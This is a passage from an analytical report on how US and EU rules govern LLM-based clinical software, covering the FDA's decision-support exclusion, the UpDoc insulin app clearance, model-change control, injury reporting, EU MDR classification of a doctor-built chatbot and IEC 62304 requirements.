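But a doctor who checks every reason the tool gives will still miss what it left out. Suppose an older note in the same chart records low sodium, low blood pressure and darkening skin. Together these suggest that the patient's adrenal glands are also failing. Levothyroxine can cause a life-threatening crisis in such a patient unless doctors treat the adrenal problem first. The tool's explanation is accurate but covers only the thyroid tests. The doctor would have to read the whole chart to find the danger, and the tool was supposed to save that work.

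The Mount Sinai researchers saw a related failure in ChatGPT Health, which sometimes named the warning signs of an emergency and still advised the patient to wait. A doctor could catch that mistake because the explanation contradicts the advice, but would not have that clue if the explanation supported the wrong advice.

An LLM tool can probably meet the fourth criterion if it links each statement to a passage in the chart and to a guideline, and reports what it searched for and did not find. A fluent explanation alone should not be enough. The FDA hasn't said this clearly, and the maker decides for itself whether its product passes.

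### Whether doctors do the checking

A doctor who is able to review a recommendation may still not do so. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on suggestions from an automated system. The FDA distinguishes errors of commission, in which a doctor follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which a doctor does nothing because the software gave no prompt. The FDA believes the bias grows when a decision is urgent, which is its main reason for continuing to review tools used for urgent decisions.

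Cooley objects that the only support the FDA cites is a 2004 article from an aerospace institute, published before smartphones were common. Doctors also make urgent decisions throughout their work, with or without software. The complaint about the citation is fair, because an agency that bases a national policy on a psychological effect should cite something newer, preferably about doctors and LLMs. But the concern is still plausible, since a doctor with two minutes to decide will check less than one with twenty.

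Records from a Medicare pilot called WISeR give some recent evidence on the other side. The pilot uses AI to help decide whether Medicare will cover certain treatments in six states. The Electronic Frontier Foundation obtained the records through a lawsuit. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentator's account of them, reports that the AI approved 62% of requests in Texas and that the share rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the results. The clinicians therefore approved about 58% of the requests that the AI had not.

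These figures are better evidence that human review can work than that it usually does. The reviewers clearly did not just accept the software's output, but reviewing requests was their job, while a doctor using a CDS tool has a patient waiting. The figures also don't show how often the AI approved a request it should have refused, or whether anyone would have noticed.

### What HTI-5 removes from certified records

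A hospital that knows how the maker built and tested the tool can do some of this checking before any doctor uses it. Since January 2025, a federal rule has helped hospitals get that information. The rule covers electronic record systems certified under a programme of the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of HHS. Certification is voluntary, but HHS (2023) said certified products supported care at more than 96% of hospitals and in 78% of doctors' offices.

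If a certified system included a predictive tool, such as a score for a patient's risk of returning to hospital, the developer had to give users access to 31 facts about it. These "source attributes" covered who built and funded the tool, which patients it was for, what data it was trained on, how well it performed and how the developer would monitor it. People often call such a list a model card or compare it to a nutrition label. The developer also had to manage the tool's risks.

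On 26 October 2026 ONC finalised the HTI-5 rule, which ends both requirements on 28 December, the effective date GAO gives. ONC had proposed to remove 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria (California Attorney General, 2026). According to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026), the final rule removes 14 and revises seven. ONC therefore dropped much of its original plan but kept its proposal on model cards.

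ONC said that clinicians rarely opened the model cards while treating patients and that the cost of compliance discouraged investment. It expects the whole rule to save about $108 million a year, with a present value of $1.55 billion. It also said algorithm safety is a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination in health care.

The point about clinicians is probably correct, but it overlooks the cards' other readers. Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of public comments on the subject opposed removing the cards, and that some said they were really for the hospital staff who buy software and monitor its safety. These staff can use the cards to compare what a vendor promised with what the tool later does. *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), an opinion piece published in The Regulatory Review before the final rule, also argued that HTI-5 would weaken oversight.

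ONC's reliance on the FDA works poorly for tools that meet the four criteria, because the FDA has no device authority over them, and only slightly better for tools under enforcement discretion. The FDA recommends that CDS makers disclose some of the same facts, including the data they relied on and their validation results. A careful maker will do so to support its claim to the exclusion, but the agency does not routinely check.

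Hospitals can still demand the 31 attributes in their contracts and ask for them again whenever the vendor changes the model, and a large hospital with an AI committee may well do so. The two doctors in Ohio have no committee and little bargaining power, so they will probably get only what the vendor chooses to publish.

### Warning letters and the FDA's staff

The FDA can send a public warning letter to a company it believes is selling an unauthorised device. In July 2025 it sent one to WHOOP, whose wearable sensor estimates blood pressure. WHOOP called this a wellness feature, but the FDA replied that blood pressure is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high and low blood pressure, and that the product was therefore a device however WHOOP described it.

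Six months later the agency largely abandoned that position. Its revised wellness policy, issued the same day as the CDS guidance, allows non-invasive products to estimate blood pressure or even blood glucose if the maker intends the numbers only for wellness. These products can't guide medical treatment or substitute for an authorised device, and numbers that look like clinical ones need validation. Gonzalez and Newberger, who thought the FDA's legal theory weak from the start, write that the new policy "guts" the letter.

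The WHOOP case involved a sensor, not an LLM, so it is only indirect evidence of how the FDA would treat a chatbot for doctors. But it suggests that a company with a borderline product now has less to fear from a warning letter. A competitor that followed the agency's earlier view and kept its product off the market would have lost months of sales.

The FDA also has difficulty finding borderline products. A company that claims the exclusion for a CDS tool doesn't register with the agency or report injuries to it, so staff have to learn of the tool from an advertisement, a complaint or news of a death. In March 2025 HHS announced a plan to cut about 3,500 FDA jobs, although it said the cuts would spare device reviewers and inspectors. Reviewers mostly assess products that companies submit, so keeping them does little to help the agency find tools that were never submitted.

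### How much review is enough

Supporters of lighter rules have a strong case against the 2022 guidance. Critics, including the chairman of the Senate's health committee, said the FDA had added conditions that Congress never wrote. *FDA Stands Its Ground on CDS Guidance*, a blog post by the insurer Medmarc, describes a petition arguing that the guidance restricted the information doctors could use and therefore what they could tell their patients. Strict rules also favoured large companies. Gonzalez and Newberger recall smaller wearable makers that cautiously asked the FDA about their products and learned that the products counted as devices, while big technology firms were already selling similar products without clearance.

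Paragon Health Institute, a think tank that favours lighter regulation, makes a sensible argument for concentrating on the riskiest products. It proposes special monitoring only for AI devices that have unpredictable outputs and could seriously harm patients, with general safety rules for the rest. That would spare the makers of simple risk calculators a good deal of paperwork. But an LLM that proposes treatments meets both criteria, so it would still need monitoring under Paragon's proposal.

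The four criteria sort products by whether they analyze images, how urgent the decision is and who the user is, which are reasonable signs of risk for conventional software. The criteria don't cover whether the software gives the same answer each time it gets the same input, so a fixed formula and an LLM can receive the same treatment if both advise a doctor on a routine case.

The main objection to lighter rules is that nobody has to show that an excluded tool works. Gonzalez and Newberger, who generally think the FDA has been too cautious about low-risk software, still worry that unvalidated risk scores and diagnoses could harm patients. Doctors are supposed to catch a tool's mistakes, but a single doctor may see too few cases to notice a rare one. If the thyroid tool overlooks adrenal failure in one patient in 2,000, each doctor who uses it may see the mistake once or never. A study before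 launch, or injury reports afterwards, could reveal the pattern.

Full device review for every CDS tool would be excessive and would delay some useful ones. A modest alternative would be to require makers of LLM tools to register, publish their test results and report serious injuries. The FDA has cleared UpDoc, a device that contains a language model, so formal review of such software is possible. The ASCO Post reports that in August 2026 the agency also asked for comments on a possible risk-based framework for generative AI devices. That framework would cover only devices, so it would not apply to an LLM tool that meets the four criteria.

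## The FDA's clearance of UpDoc, a device with a language model inside

On 23 December 2025 the FDA cleared UpDoc, a prescription app that adults with type 2 diabetes use to find out how much insulin to inject. Patients can type or speak their glucose readings and symptoms. UpDoc does much the same job as the Ohio clinic's calculator, but its maker had to submit evidence to the FDA before selling it.

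The FDA's public documents on the clearance never mention AI or a language model, and they call the part that talks to patients the "UpDoc Agent". The claim that it uses LLMs comes from a press release UpDoc (2026) issued six months later, which describes the product as the first FDA-cleared software device with patient-facing LLMs. In *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), published the same day, the consultancy Innolitics could not tell whether the release referred to the December clearance or a newer one. *The FDA cleared its first patient facing LLM*, from the law firm Steptoe's newsletter, treats the release as referring to the December clearance, which is very probably right.

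### What the FDA cleared

The FDA's database entry, *510(k) Premarket Notification*, gives the number K253281 and shows that the review took 85 days. It lists UpDoc as a class II drug-dose calculator, under a regulation originally meant for lung-function calculators. That regulation covers devices that calculate values from empirical equations and, as Innolitics notes, has no detailed list of controls for modern software.

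The clearance letter from the FDA (2025) comes with a summary that UpDoc wrote. The app is intended for medication management in adults with type 2 diabetes, and it gives them insulin instructions that follow a plan set by their clinician. The predicate, or older comparison device, is Hygieia's d-Nav. Like UpDoc, d-Nav calculates the next insulin dose for adults with type 2 diabetes and requires a prescription.

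The two products differ in ways that affect safety. A d-Nav patient enters data on a keypad, while an UpDoc patient can also speak or chat. Unlike d-Nav, UpDoc takes symptoms into account. It can raise a dose every 3 to 10 days, depending on the insulin, while d-Nav raises it at most once a week.

The clinician uses a web portal to set the plan in advance, choosing the insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose target and the rule for adjusting the dose. The plan also covers what should happen if the patient reports low glucose or particular symptoms. UpDoc then changes the dose within that plan without the clinician approving each change. The portal keeps a log of readings and doses, and repeated decreases trigger a review by the clinician.

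Innolitics describes the design as conversation on the outside, structured data in the middle and a protocol on the inside. The FDA's documents support most of this description. They name a Conversation Service and a separate Clinical Service, and explain that the software computes doses from the clinician's settings. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, the reviewers' account, adds that future changes must keep the dosing logic "deterministic", meaning the same inputs always give the same dose. The middle layer is mostly inferred from UpDoc's patents, which describe an LLM filling in set fields, such as a glucose value, for a dosing algorithm. The public documents do not explain exactly what one service passes to the other, or whether the LLM composes the sentence that tells the patient the dose.

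UpDoc's marketing describes more than the FDA cleared. The June release describes software that adjusts medications, arranges laboratory tests and records its work in the patient's chart. The clearance covers instructions for insulin and related safety advice. Writing to a chart may not need clearance, but UpDoc would need a new clearance before selling the app to adjust other drugs, such as those for blood pressure.

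By clearing UpDoc through the 510(k) route, the FDA accepted that talking to an LLM raises no new kind of safety question compared with typing on a keypad. This is reasonable in that an LLM can misrecord a reading and a patient can mistype one, and either mistake puts a wrong number into the same sort of formula. But an LLM can also overlook a symptom or answer a question its maker never expected, which a keypad cannot do. If the FDA had disagreed, UpDoc would probably have needed the De Novo route, which can take more than a year according to Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos*. Other companies can now cite UpDoc as a predicate for their own devices.

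### One conversation, from the patient's words to the dose

Suppose a doctor at the Ohio clinic prescribes UpDoc to a patient who injects 20 units of long-acting insulin every evening. The doctor sets a target of 80 to 130 mg/dL for glucose before breakfast. Every three days, the software averages the last three morning readings and adds 2 units to the dose if the average is above 130. If the patient reports symptoms of low glucose, it cuts the dose by 4 units. The maximum dose is 40 units.

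The last two readings were 124 and 121. This morning the patient tells the app, "It was one-eighteen. I woke up sweaty around four, but I had some crackers and I'm fine now." Sweating at night is a common sign that glucose has dropped too low, so the plan calls for 16 units.

| Step | Possible error | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| The app records the reading | It enters 180 instead of 118 | A connected glucose meter, or a patient who checks the log |
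| The app records symptoms | It leaves out the sweating | No specific check in the public documents |
| The Clinical Service calculates the dose | None by the LLM, if the design is as described | Fixed rules, including the maximum dose |
| The app tells the patient the dose | It gives the wrong number, or "sixteen" sounds like "sixty" | The written instructions in the app, if the patient reads them |
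| The patient asks whether to take extra before a party | It makes up an answer | No specific check in the public documents |

If the app enters 180, the average rises from 121 to about 142. If it also misses the sweating, the rules add 2 units and the patient injects 22 units instead of 16. UpDoc limits each change to 20% of the dose unless the clinician sets another limit. Going from 20 units to 22 is only a 10% increase, so the default limit would allow it even though the dose should have gone down.

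Missing the sweating is more worrying than mishearing the number, because UpDoc's main new safety feature depends on the app recording symptoms. If a patient reports a symptom that the plan does not cover, the software locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention. UpDoc writes that its product "does not interpret or diagnose symptoms" and only logs whether they are present. But if an LLM does the logging, it has to classify "sweaty around four" as a symptom or small talk, which is a kind of interpretation.

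A good design could deal with several of these errors. The app could read back "118, and you woke up sweating" before calculating anything, and ordinary code could insert the dose into a fixed sentence without passing it through the LLM. Innolitics thinks such confirmations and checks are likely. UpDoc may well have them, but its public summary does not describe them.

### The evidence UpDoc submitted

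UpDoc tested its software under IEC 62304, the international standard for medical device software, and ran cybersecurity and human factors tests. In a human factors test, intended users try the product while researchers look for dangerous mistakes. UpDoc's participants were clinicians who manage diabetes and adults with type 2 diabetes whose experience with technology varied. The FDA reviewers concluded that these users could operate the app safely and that the software documentation was sufficient for a product whose failure could seriously hurt someone.

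Neither document gives the number of participants, the number of test conversations or an acceptable error rate for recording what patients say. The reviewers entered "Not applicable" under both non-clinical performance and clinical studies. UpDoc wrote in its summary, "No clinical testing was performed."

The only numerical limits are for future changes. Modified software must pass 100% of its automated tests, and data from a new source, such as another glucose monitor, must match manually entered values exactly. That standard is sensible for a connection between two programs, which either copies a reading of 118 correctly or doesn't. A perfect test score is weaker evidence that an LLM is reliable. If a model records 300 test conversations without a mistake, its true error rate could still be almost 1% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). At that rate, a patient who talked to such an app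 every day could expect three or four wrong entries a year.

UpDoc's founders led a randomised trial of an earlier version of the idea at Stanford before they started the company, according to *FDA clears first LLM as a medical device* by IntuitionLabs, a consultancy. Digital Health Insights reports that patients who used a voice assistant reached their best insulin dose sooner than those with standard care, took their insulin more reliably and had better glucose control. Those results support letting software adjust insulin between appointments, but they are weak evidence about the LLM. The trial ended in December 2022, before the release of GPT-4, which the company reportedly used in 2024 along with models from Google.

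The FDA warns that its public summaries leave out most of what companies may submit, so UpDoc's unpublished application may be much more thorough and could include thousands of test conversations. A hospital deciding whether to use the app would have to ask for them. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* that the agency acknowledged in August 2026 that tests designed for bounded inputs and fixed outputs may not suit generative AI. It had cleared UpDoc eight months earlier, apparently based on fairly conventional tests.

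### When the supplier changes the model

UpDoc has not said publicly which models the cleared version uses. The models from 2024 are now old, so the company has probably replaced them at least once or will have to.

A device maker must submit a new 510(k) for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or for a major change to the intended use. The maker decides whether a change meets either test and documents its reasons. The FDA's quality rules also require the maker to review and approve smaller changes before making them. If a supplier replaces the LLM without telling UpDoc, nobody at UpDoc will have reviewed the change.

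A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) can make some changes easier. The maker lists them in its application together with the tests each must pass. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can later make those changes without a new 510(k). The FDA authorised UpDoc's plan as part of the clearance. The reviewers announce six categories of change and then list only five:

- New default settings and definitions, including the maximum dose a clinician can set and which symptoms the system recognises
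- Additional insulin products
- More dosing features, such as carbohydrate counting and corrections before meals
- Changes to the interface, including new languages
- New ways to enter data, such as other glucose monitors or voice commands

Some of these are substantial. The third would let UpDoc add most of what the Ohio calculator does, including carbohydrate arithmetic, without going back to the FDA. New languages count as interface changes, which makes sense for translated buttons, but translation can affect the dose if the LLM also has to interpret a patient's description of dizziness in Mandarin.

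A new foundation model is not on the list. UpDoc would have to stretch the category for adding input methods to argue that a better model fits it. UpDoc has to assess whether any change outside the plan needs a new 510(k). Replacing the model probably needs one if the new model records symptoms differently, because a missed symptom can lead to the wrong dose. If thorough testing shows no meaningful difference, UpDoc could reasonably document that result and make the change without a new 510(k).

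A PCCP could cover a model change if the maker planned for it. For example, UpDoc's maker might keep 5,000 recorded patient statements with correct answers that clinicians have agreed on. The plan would let the maker adopt a new model only if that model missed no more symptoms than the old one and made no dangerous errors with numbers. The FDA could judge the test and the limits without knowing which model would come next. This is harder than authorising a new brand of insulin, because nobody can list every way a new LLM might behave differently.

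Version pinning gives the maker time to run such a test. The maker's software requests one specific version of the model rather than the latest, and the supplier keeps providing that version until an announced date. This prevents unannounced changes, but the maker must still switch before the supplier retires the version, even if the FDA is still reviewing the replacement. A contract can require long notice, though a company with $18 million in funding has limited influence over the largest AI suppliers.

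Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) recommends both pinning and notice, along with a check its author proposed to the FDA in 2024. The device maker would run the same test cases every night to detect unannounced changes to the supplier's model. This is inexpensive and worth doing, but a patient could still get a wrong dose before the next test. The FDA has also suggested a voluntary master file in which suppliers would confidentially describe their models to the agency.

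### Injury reports and recalls

After clearance, UpDoc must tell the FDA, generally within 30 days, if it learns that its product may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause or contribute to such harm if it happened again. Hospitals and nursing homes have their own reporting duties, but doctors' offices do not. Patients and doctors can report voluntarily.

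If UpDoc corrects a product to reduce a risk to health, it normally has to tell the FDA within 10 working days, and the agency may classify the correction as a recall. A recalled pump has to come back from the patient, but the company can usually fix software like UpDoc's on its own servers, and the patient may notice nothing. It can also quickly return to the previous LLM if the supplier still offers it.

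IntuitionLabs' *FDA approved AI medical devices list* cites a study of 691 FDA-cleared AI devices. Companies later recalled 5.8% of them, or about 40 devices, mostly because of software problems. Data from randomised trials was cited for only 1.6%. Safety is hard to judge from the recall rate, because a low rate can mean either that few devices fail or that few people notice the failures.

Earlier FDA authorisations of AI devices provide almost no evidence about LLMs. *How AI is used in FDA-authorized medical devices*, a 2025 review in npj Digital Medicine, examined 1,016 authorisations and found none that involved an LLM. The most common use was measuring or analysing images. If such software misses a bleed on a brain scan, a radiologist can open the same scan months later and see the mistake. UpDoc announced its first hospital deployments only in June 2026, so it has had little time to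 build up a comparable record.

The reporting system is likely to miss most wrong sentences. Suppose the Ohio patient injects 22 units instead of 16, wakes up shaking and drinks some juice. The patient will probably blame a light dinner. If the patient ends up in an emergency room, the doctors will treat the low glucose, which is common in people on insulin. To find the real cause, someone would have to compare what the patient told the app with what the app recorded. The clinic has no duty to report the incident, and UpDoc cannot report an error it doesn't know about.

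LLM errors also fit poorly into the definition of a reportable malfunction, which depends on what would happen if the fault recurred. An engineer who replays the sentence about the crackers may find that the model now records the sweating correctly. That wouldn't justify closing the case, because the model could miss the same symptom next week. It is more useful to measure how often the model misses symptoms across many conversations.

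UpDoc is better placed than most companies to answer that. If it keeps the conversations, it can have clinicians check a random thousand of them each month against the recorded data. An error rate of 1% would produce about ten mistakes in each sample, so UpDoc could notice the problem long before anyone linked an injury to the app. The public documents don't mention such a check, and the general reporting rules don't require one.

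### Other devices with language models

UpDoc was the only LLM device that the FDA was publicly known to have authorised by early December 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* gives a total of about 1,450 authorised AI devices.

The count could be wrong, because an outsider cannot easily recognise an LLM device in the FDA's records. On 3 March 2026, ten weeks after the clearance, Aguilar (2026) reported in *HHS starts phasing out Claude*, a newsletter from the health news outlet STAT, that the agency had yet to authorise one. Someone who had read UpDoc's public file could have reached the same conclusion. The FDA compiles its list of AI devices mainly by searching published summaries and device classifications for AI-related terms. UpDoc's documents contain none, so the search would probably miss it. The agency has said it will explore ways to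 tag devices that use foundation models, which would solve the problem if it required makers to declare them.

The closest comparisons to UpDoc are quite different products. In January 2026 the FDA cleared a system from Aidoc (2026) that uses a foundation model to flag urgent findings on medical scans. It has 11 new indications alongside three existing ones, and it does not talk to patients. A closer match is the startup RecovryAI's chatbot for people recovering from joint replacement. The chatbot received a breakthrough designation, which speeds up the FDA's work with a company but does not permit sales. Steptoe found no authorised AI device for mental health as of July.

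Future LLM devices may reach patients without appearing in the tally. Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026), summarising a STAT report, describes an FDA pilot that lets some generative AI products be used before their makers have to prove they are safe.

In September, UpDoc (2026) announced that ARPA-H, a federal agency that funds health research, had chosen it to lead development of an autonomous clinical AI system, with Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA taking part. In December, the FDA cleared the UpDoc device to follow a treatment plan that a clinician has already set, so the clearance would not cover a system that chose the plan itself.

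## A Norwegian doctor builds a chatbot, and what EU device law asks of its code

Damoun Nassehi, a doctor in Norwegian general practice, built a chatbot for patients by describing it to AI coding tools. He had no formal training in software engineering, whereas UpDoc had investors, engineers and an FDA application.

*Physician-Led AI Development in Primary Care* (Nassehi, 2026) describes Sokrates AI, an open-source chatbot that asked patients about their history before a consultation. Nassehi built it almost entirely with OpenAI's Codex and GPT-4 and the code editor Cursor, and ran it on a GDPR-compliant server. About 20 patients used it informally over one month in autumn 2025. It seemed most useful for e-consultations, where doctor and patient write to each other at different times, and for patients disclosing psychological or social problems. Nassehi then dropped it because it was a burden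 to implement and simpler alternatives were available for routine use.

Nassehi mainly argues that a practising doctor can now build a working clinical application alone. Nassehi also suspects that LLMs are unsuitable for triage, but offers this only as a hypothesis, which is sensible after 20 patients. No injury, data leak or official inquiry involving Sokrates is publicly known.

Michał Nedoszytko, a cardiologist in Belgium with more than 20 years of experience in computing, built a similar tool called Previsit AI. Patients give their history at home, where they can look up their prescriptions, and the doctor verifies it. Nedoszytko expected regulatory difficulty and so did not try to launch in Europe at first, according to ICT&Health's *Doctors can now turn ideas into working AI tools in days* (2026). When a Belgian hospital did pilot the tool, its data protection officer began asking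 questions almost immediately. Nedoszytko thinks doctors can build prototypes in days but professional engineers still have to review them for security, code quality and compliance.

### Whether a history-taking chatbot is a device

The EU MDR applies in Norway through the European Economic Area agreement, however few patients a device is used for. The Finnish medicines regulator, Fimea, notes that the manufacturer must decide whether its software is a device and, if so, in which class. Here the manufacturer is either Nassehi or the practice. No authority is known to have classified Sokrates, so the analysis that follows is unofficial.

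The main guidance is MDCG 2019-11, from a group with representatives from every member state. The European Commission's *Update MDCG 2019-11 rev.1* (2025) dates the current revision to 17 June 2025. According to OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2019-11* (2026), a guide for software companies, the revision clarified intended purpose, software made of several modules, and Rule 11. The guidance is not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

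MDCG's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software* (2019) sets out five questions. They are unchanged in a draft of the revision from May 2025, MDCG's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software* (2025). For Sokrates, the answers are probably these:

1. Is it software? Yes.
2. Is it an accessory to a device, or does it control one? No.
3. Does it do more than store, send or simply search for data? A web form that passes answers to the doctor does not. A chatbot that chooses each question in light of the last answer probably does, and one that summarises the conversation almost certainly does.
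4. Does it act for the benefit of individual patients? Yes.
5. Does it have a medical purpose, such as diagnosis or treatment? This is arguable.

Software does not become a medical device merely by giving a doctor a patient's history, even though the history helps with diagnosis. The draft lists a module that stores patients' medical history among those that are not devices. However, software that creates or modifies medical information may be a device if it does so for a medical purpose. The maker of Sokrates can reasonably argue that it falls outside the regulation if its stated purpose is to save time by writing down what patients report. That argument is much weaker if the maker advertises that its questions help doctors catch serious illness.

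If the chatbot suggests how urgent a patient's case is, it is clearly a medical device. The draft gives a close comparison from hospital laboratories. Software that orders tests and returns results is not a device, but a module that uses patient data to judge how critical the tests are and automatically reprioritises them is. A chatbot that sorts a doctor's patients in the same way would be hard to distinguish from that module.

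Some tools do both jobs. *Healthcare leaders' experiences of implementing artificial intelligence for medical history-taking and triage* describes one, used by public clinics in four Swedish regions, that questions patients through a chat and then gives staff a report with the symptoms, the urgency and a list of possible diagnoses. The professionals still decide what to do, but that doesn't exempt the tool from the EU MDR, which has no exclusion like the American one for clinical decision support.

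The guidance expressly rules out risk as a criterion for whether software is a device, so the potential for harm does not affect the answer to any of the five questions. If Sokrates summarised a conversation and left out the patient's chest pain, the patient could die, but that risk would not make Sokrates a device. Risk matters only later, when the maker works out the device's class.

A maker can also turn an LLM chatbot into a medical device without changing its code. Adding "tell the doctor which patients to see today" to the chatbot's instructions would give it a new medical function. The draft requires manufacturers to check whether such a change makes their software a device, but a doctor who thinks of the instruction as a setting is unlikely to check.

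### Which class Rule 11 would give it

Under Rule 11, software that informs decisions is in class IIa by default. It is in class IIb if those decisions may cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and in class III if they may cause death or irreversible deterioration.

Read literally, this would put a great deal of software in class III, since a wrong decision about almost any sick person may cause death. The draft softens the rule by asking whether such harm is "reasonably likely" if the software's information is wrong. It also includes a table, based on the work of the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), that combines the patient's condition with the importance of the information:

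| Patient's condition | Information used to diagnose or treat | Information that drives the decision | Information that only informs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | III | IIb | IIa |
| Serious | IIb | IIa | IIa |
| Not serious | IIa | IIa | IIa |

If Sokrates is a device, it would be in class IIa, because its patient histories only inform the doctor's decision. A version that suggested how urgent a case is would probably be in class IIb, because the IMDRF treats triage as driving the decision, and some people who contact a general practice are having a heart attack.

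Class I does not appear in the table. The draft's examples of class I software are an app that helps people conceive and one that turns symbols into speech for people who have difficulty communicating. A doctor's chatbot therefore tends to be either outside the regulation or in a class that requires a notified body. A difference as small as whether the software summarises a conversation can decide which.

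The United Kingdom is more lenient. The guidance *Appendix 1 symptom checkers* puts these products in class I, or in class IIa if they allow direct diagnosis. For tools that patients use themselves, even an indicative diagnosis may be enough for class IIa.

### Whether one practice could use the in-house exemption

A practice that builds a device for its own patients can avoid the notified body and the CE mark if it meets the conditions of Article 5(5). Four of these, discussed earlier in the example of the imagined clinic in Lyon, are basic safety, a quality system, no transfer to another legal entity and no equivalent product on the market. The practice must also publish a declaration that identifies the device and document its design and performance in enough detail for an authority to check. It must review experience with the device, correct problems, and explain its use of the device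 if the authority asks. Devices produced on an industrial scale do not qualify, and member states may restrict particular types of device.

A general practice can be a health institution, which the regulation defines as an organisation whose primary purpose is to care for patients or promote public health. The quality system only has to be "appropriate", so a short set of procedures might be enough for a small practice if it covered who may change the software, how they test it and what they do after an error. The declaration could go on the practice's website.

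The justification is much harder to make. Nassehi stopped partly because simpler alternatives were available, and a practice in that position would struggle to argue that its patients needed a home-made device. But the condition concerns equivalent devices, so an ordinary web form might not count against the practice. A certified product that takes histories would, and the practice would have to explain what its patients need that the product lacks.

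Publishing the code as open source could also threaten the exemption, which ends if the institution transfers the device to another legal entity. Posting code online is arguably not a transfer, because a working device also needs a server and instructions. But if Nassehi helped a neighbouring practice set up its own copy, that would look very much like a transfer. The chatbot also ran on patients' own phones or computers, while Article 5(5) covers devices used only within health institutions. The practice could reply that it ran the server and used the output.

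A well-organised practice with outside help could probably meet most of the conditions, but a doctor who builds a chatbot alone in the evenings very probably would not. The European Association of Nuclear Medicine (EANM, 2026), whose members often write their own software, supports strong device rules but complains that certifying software and in-house devices is too complex, slow and expensive. It wants lawmakers to reduce the burden on in-house development and small companies. Its members would benefit from that, but they work in hospitals with physicists and engineers, so a general practice is unlikely to find the rules easier than they do.

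### The Commission's proposed changes

On 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed simplifying the EU MDR. Its evaluation had found that the regulation made devices safer, but at a high and often disproportionate cost. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, the evaluation also found "unnecessary up-classification" of software with an indirect role in clinical decisions or a limited effect on patients. A chatbot that only takes medical histories fits that description well.

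Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025), another law firm's summary, reports that the proposal would rewrite Rule 11 to put some software in a lower class. Makers of software moved down to class I would no longer need a notified body. Nada Alkhayat, a Commission policy officer, told a conference in February that the aim was to match the class to the clinical risk and follow the IMDRF's categories more closely. Alkhayat said it was difficult to put the IMDRF's table into legal wording and invited suggestions for improving the text, according to Al-Faruque's *EU Commission MDR/IVDR includes changes to medical device software classification* (2026).

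The current guidance puts the lowest two of the IMDRF's four risk categories in class IIa. If the final text moved the lowest category to class I, a history tool for routine appointments could avoid assessment by a notified body. A tool open to every patient who contacts the practice would have a weaker case for class I, because some of those patients are critically ill. Even in class I, the maker of either tool would need technical documentation and a clinical evaluation.

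The proposal changes less for in-house devices. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation* (2025) states that the strict conditions "should in principle remain in place", though it would relax some of them. An institution could transfer a device to another health institution if public health or patients' health or safety justified it. If an equivalent product came onto the market, the institution would have a long transition period before the exemption ended. The Commission would drop the equivalence condition only for in-house diagnostic tests on samples such as blood, so the condition would remain the main obstacle for a doctor with a chatbot.

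Other parts of the proposal would help a doctor who decided to certify the product instead. Notified bodies would charge very small companies less and could agree in advance to a plan for future changes, much like the FDA's predetermined change control plans. The proposal would also change how the AI Act applies to medical devices.

Parliament's public health committee has adopted its position on the reform, according to Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten*. The committee kept most of the Commission's text but made some changes, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported on 25 November that Parliament would vote in December. Nothing changes until Parliament and the national governments agree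 on a single text, so the present Rule 11 and Article 5(5) still applied in early December 2026.

### What IEC 62304 requires of the code

A practice that relies on Article 5(5) must still meet the regulation's basic safety requirements. One requires software makers to follow the state of the art in development, risk management, security and testing. Makers usually show this by following IEC 62304, the international standard for developing and maintaining medical device software. The standard is voluntary, but a maker who doesn't follow it has to show that another method is as good.

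IEC 62304 has three safety classes, separate from the EU's risk classes. Software is in class C if its failure could contribute to death or serious injury, in class B if the worst outcome is a less serious injury, and in class A if it can't create an unacceptable risk of harm. The maker has to assume that the software will fail, however much they trust the coding agent, but protection outside the software can lower the class. If a nurse read every full conversation with Sokrates the same morning, the practice might justify a lower class than if the doctor saw only a summary. The Ohio clinic's insulin calculator belongs in class C, because a patient may inject the dose before anyone checks it.

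The class determines how much work the maker has to do and record:

| Activity | Class A | Class B | Class C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write down the requirements | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test the complete system | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Describe the overall structure | No | Yes | Yes |
| Check individual units of code | No | Yes | Yes |
| Write a detailed design for each unit | No | No | Yes |

None of these activities requires a person to write the code. The standard doesn't explicitly require a person to read every line either, since a maker can check some units with automated tools and tests. But it is hard to see how someone could approve a detailed design for software they can't follow. A doctor could vibe-code class A software and stay fairly close to the standard, though for class C they would need help from someone who can read code.

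Traceability is the part that deals most directly with mistakes like the one in the Ohio calculator. The maker must be able to follow a danger to the requirement that controls it, then to the code and to the test. For the insulin that is still active, the chain would look like this:

- **Danger:** the patient injects too much because an earlier dose is still working.
- **Requirement:** the app subtracts active insulin from the dose.
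- **Code:** the function that calculates the dose.
- **Test:** for 60 grams of carbohydrate, glucose of 220 and 2 active units, the app must show 6.

If an agent left out the subtraction, the app would show 8 and fail this test. But the test exists only because someone thought of the danger. A doctor who asks an agent for "an insulin calculator" states one requirement and leaves the agent to guess dozens of others. The agent may guess most of them correctly, but nothing on the screen shows which ones it missed.

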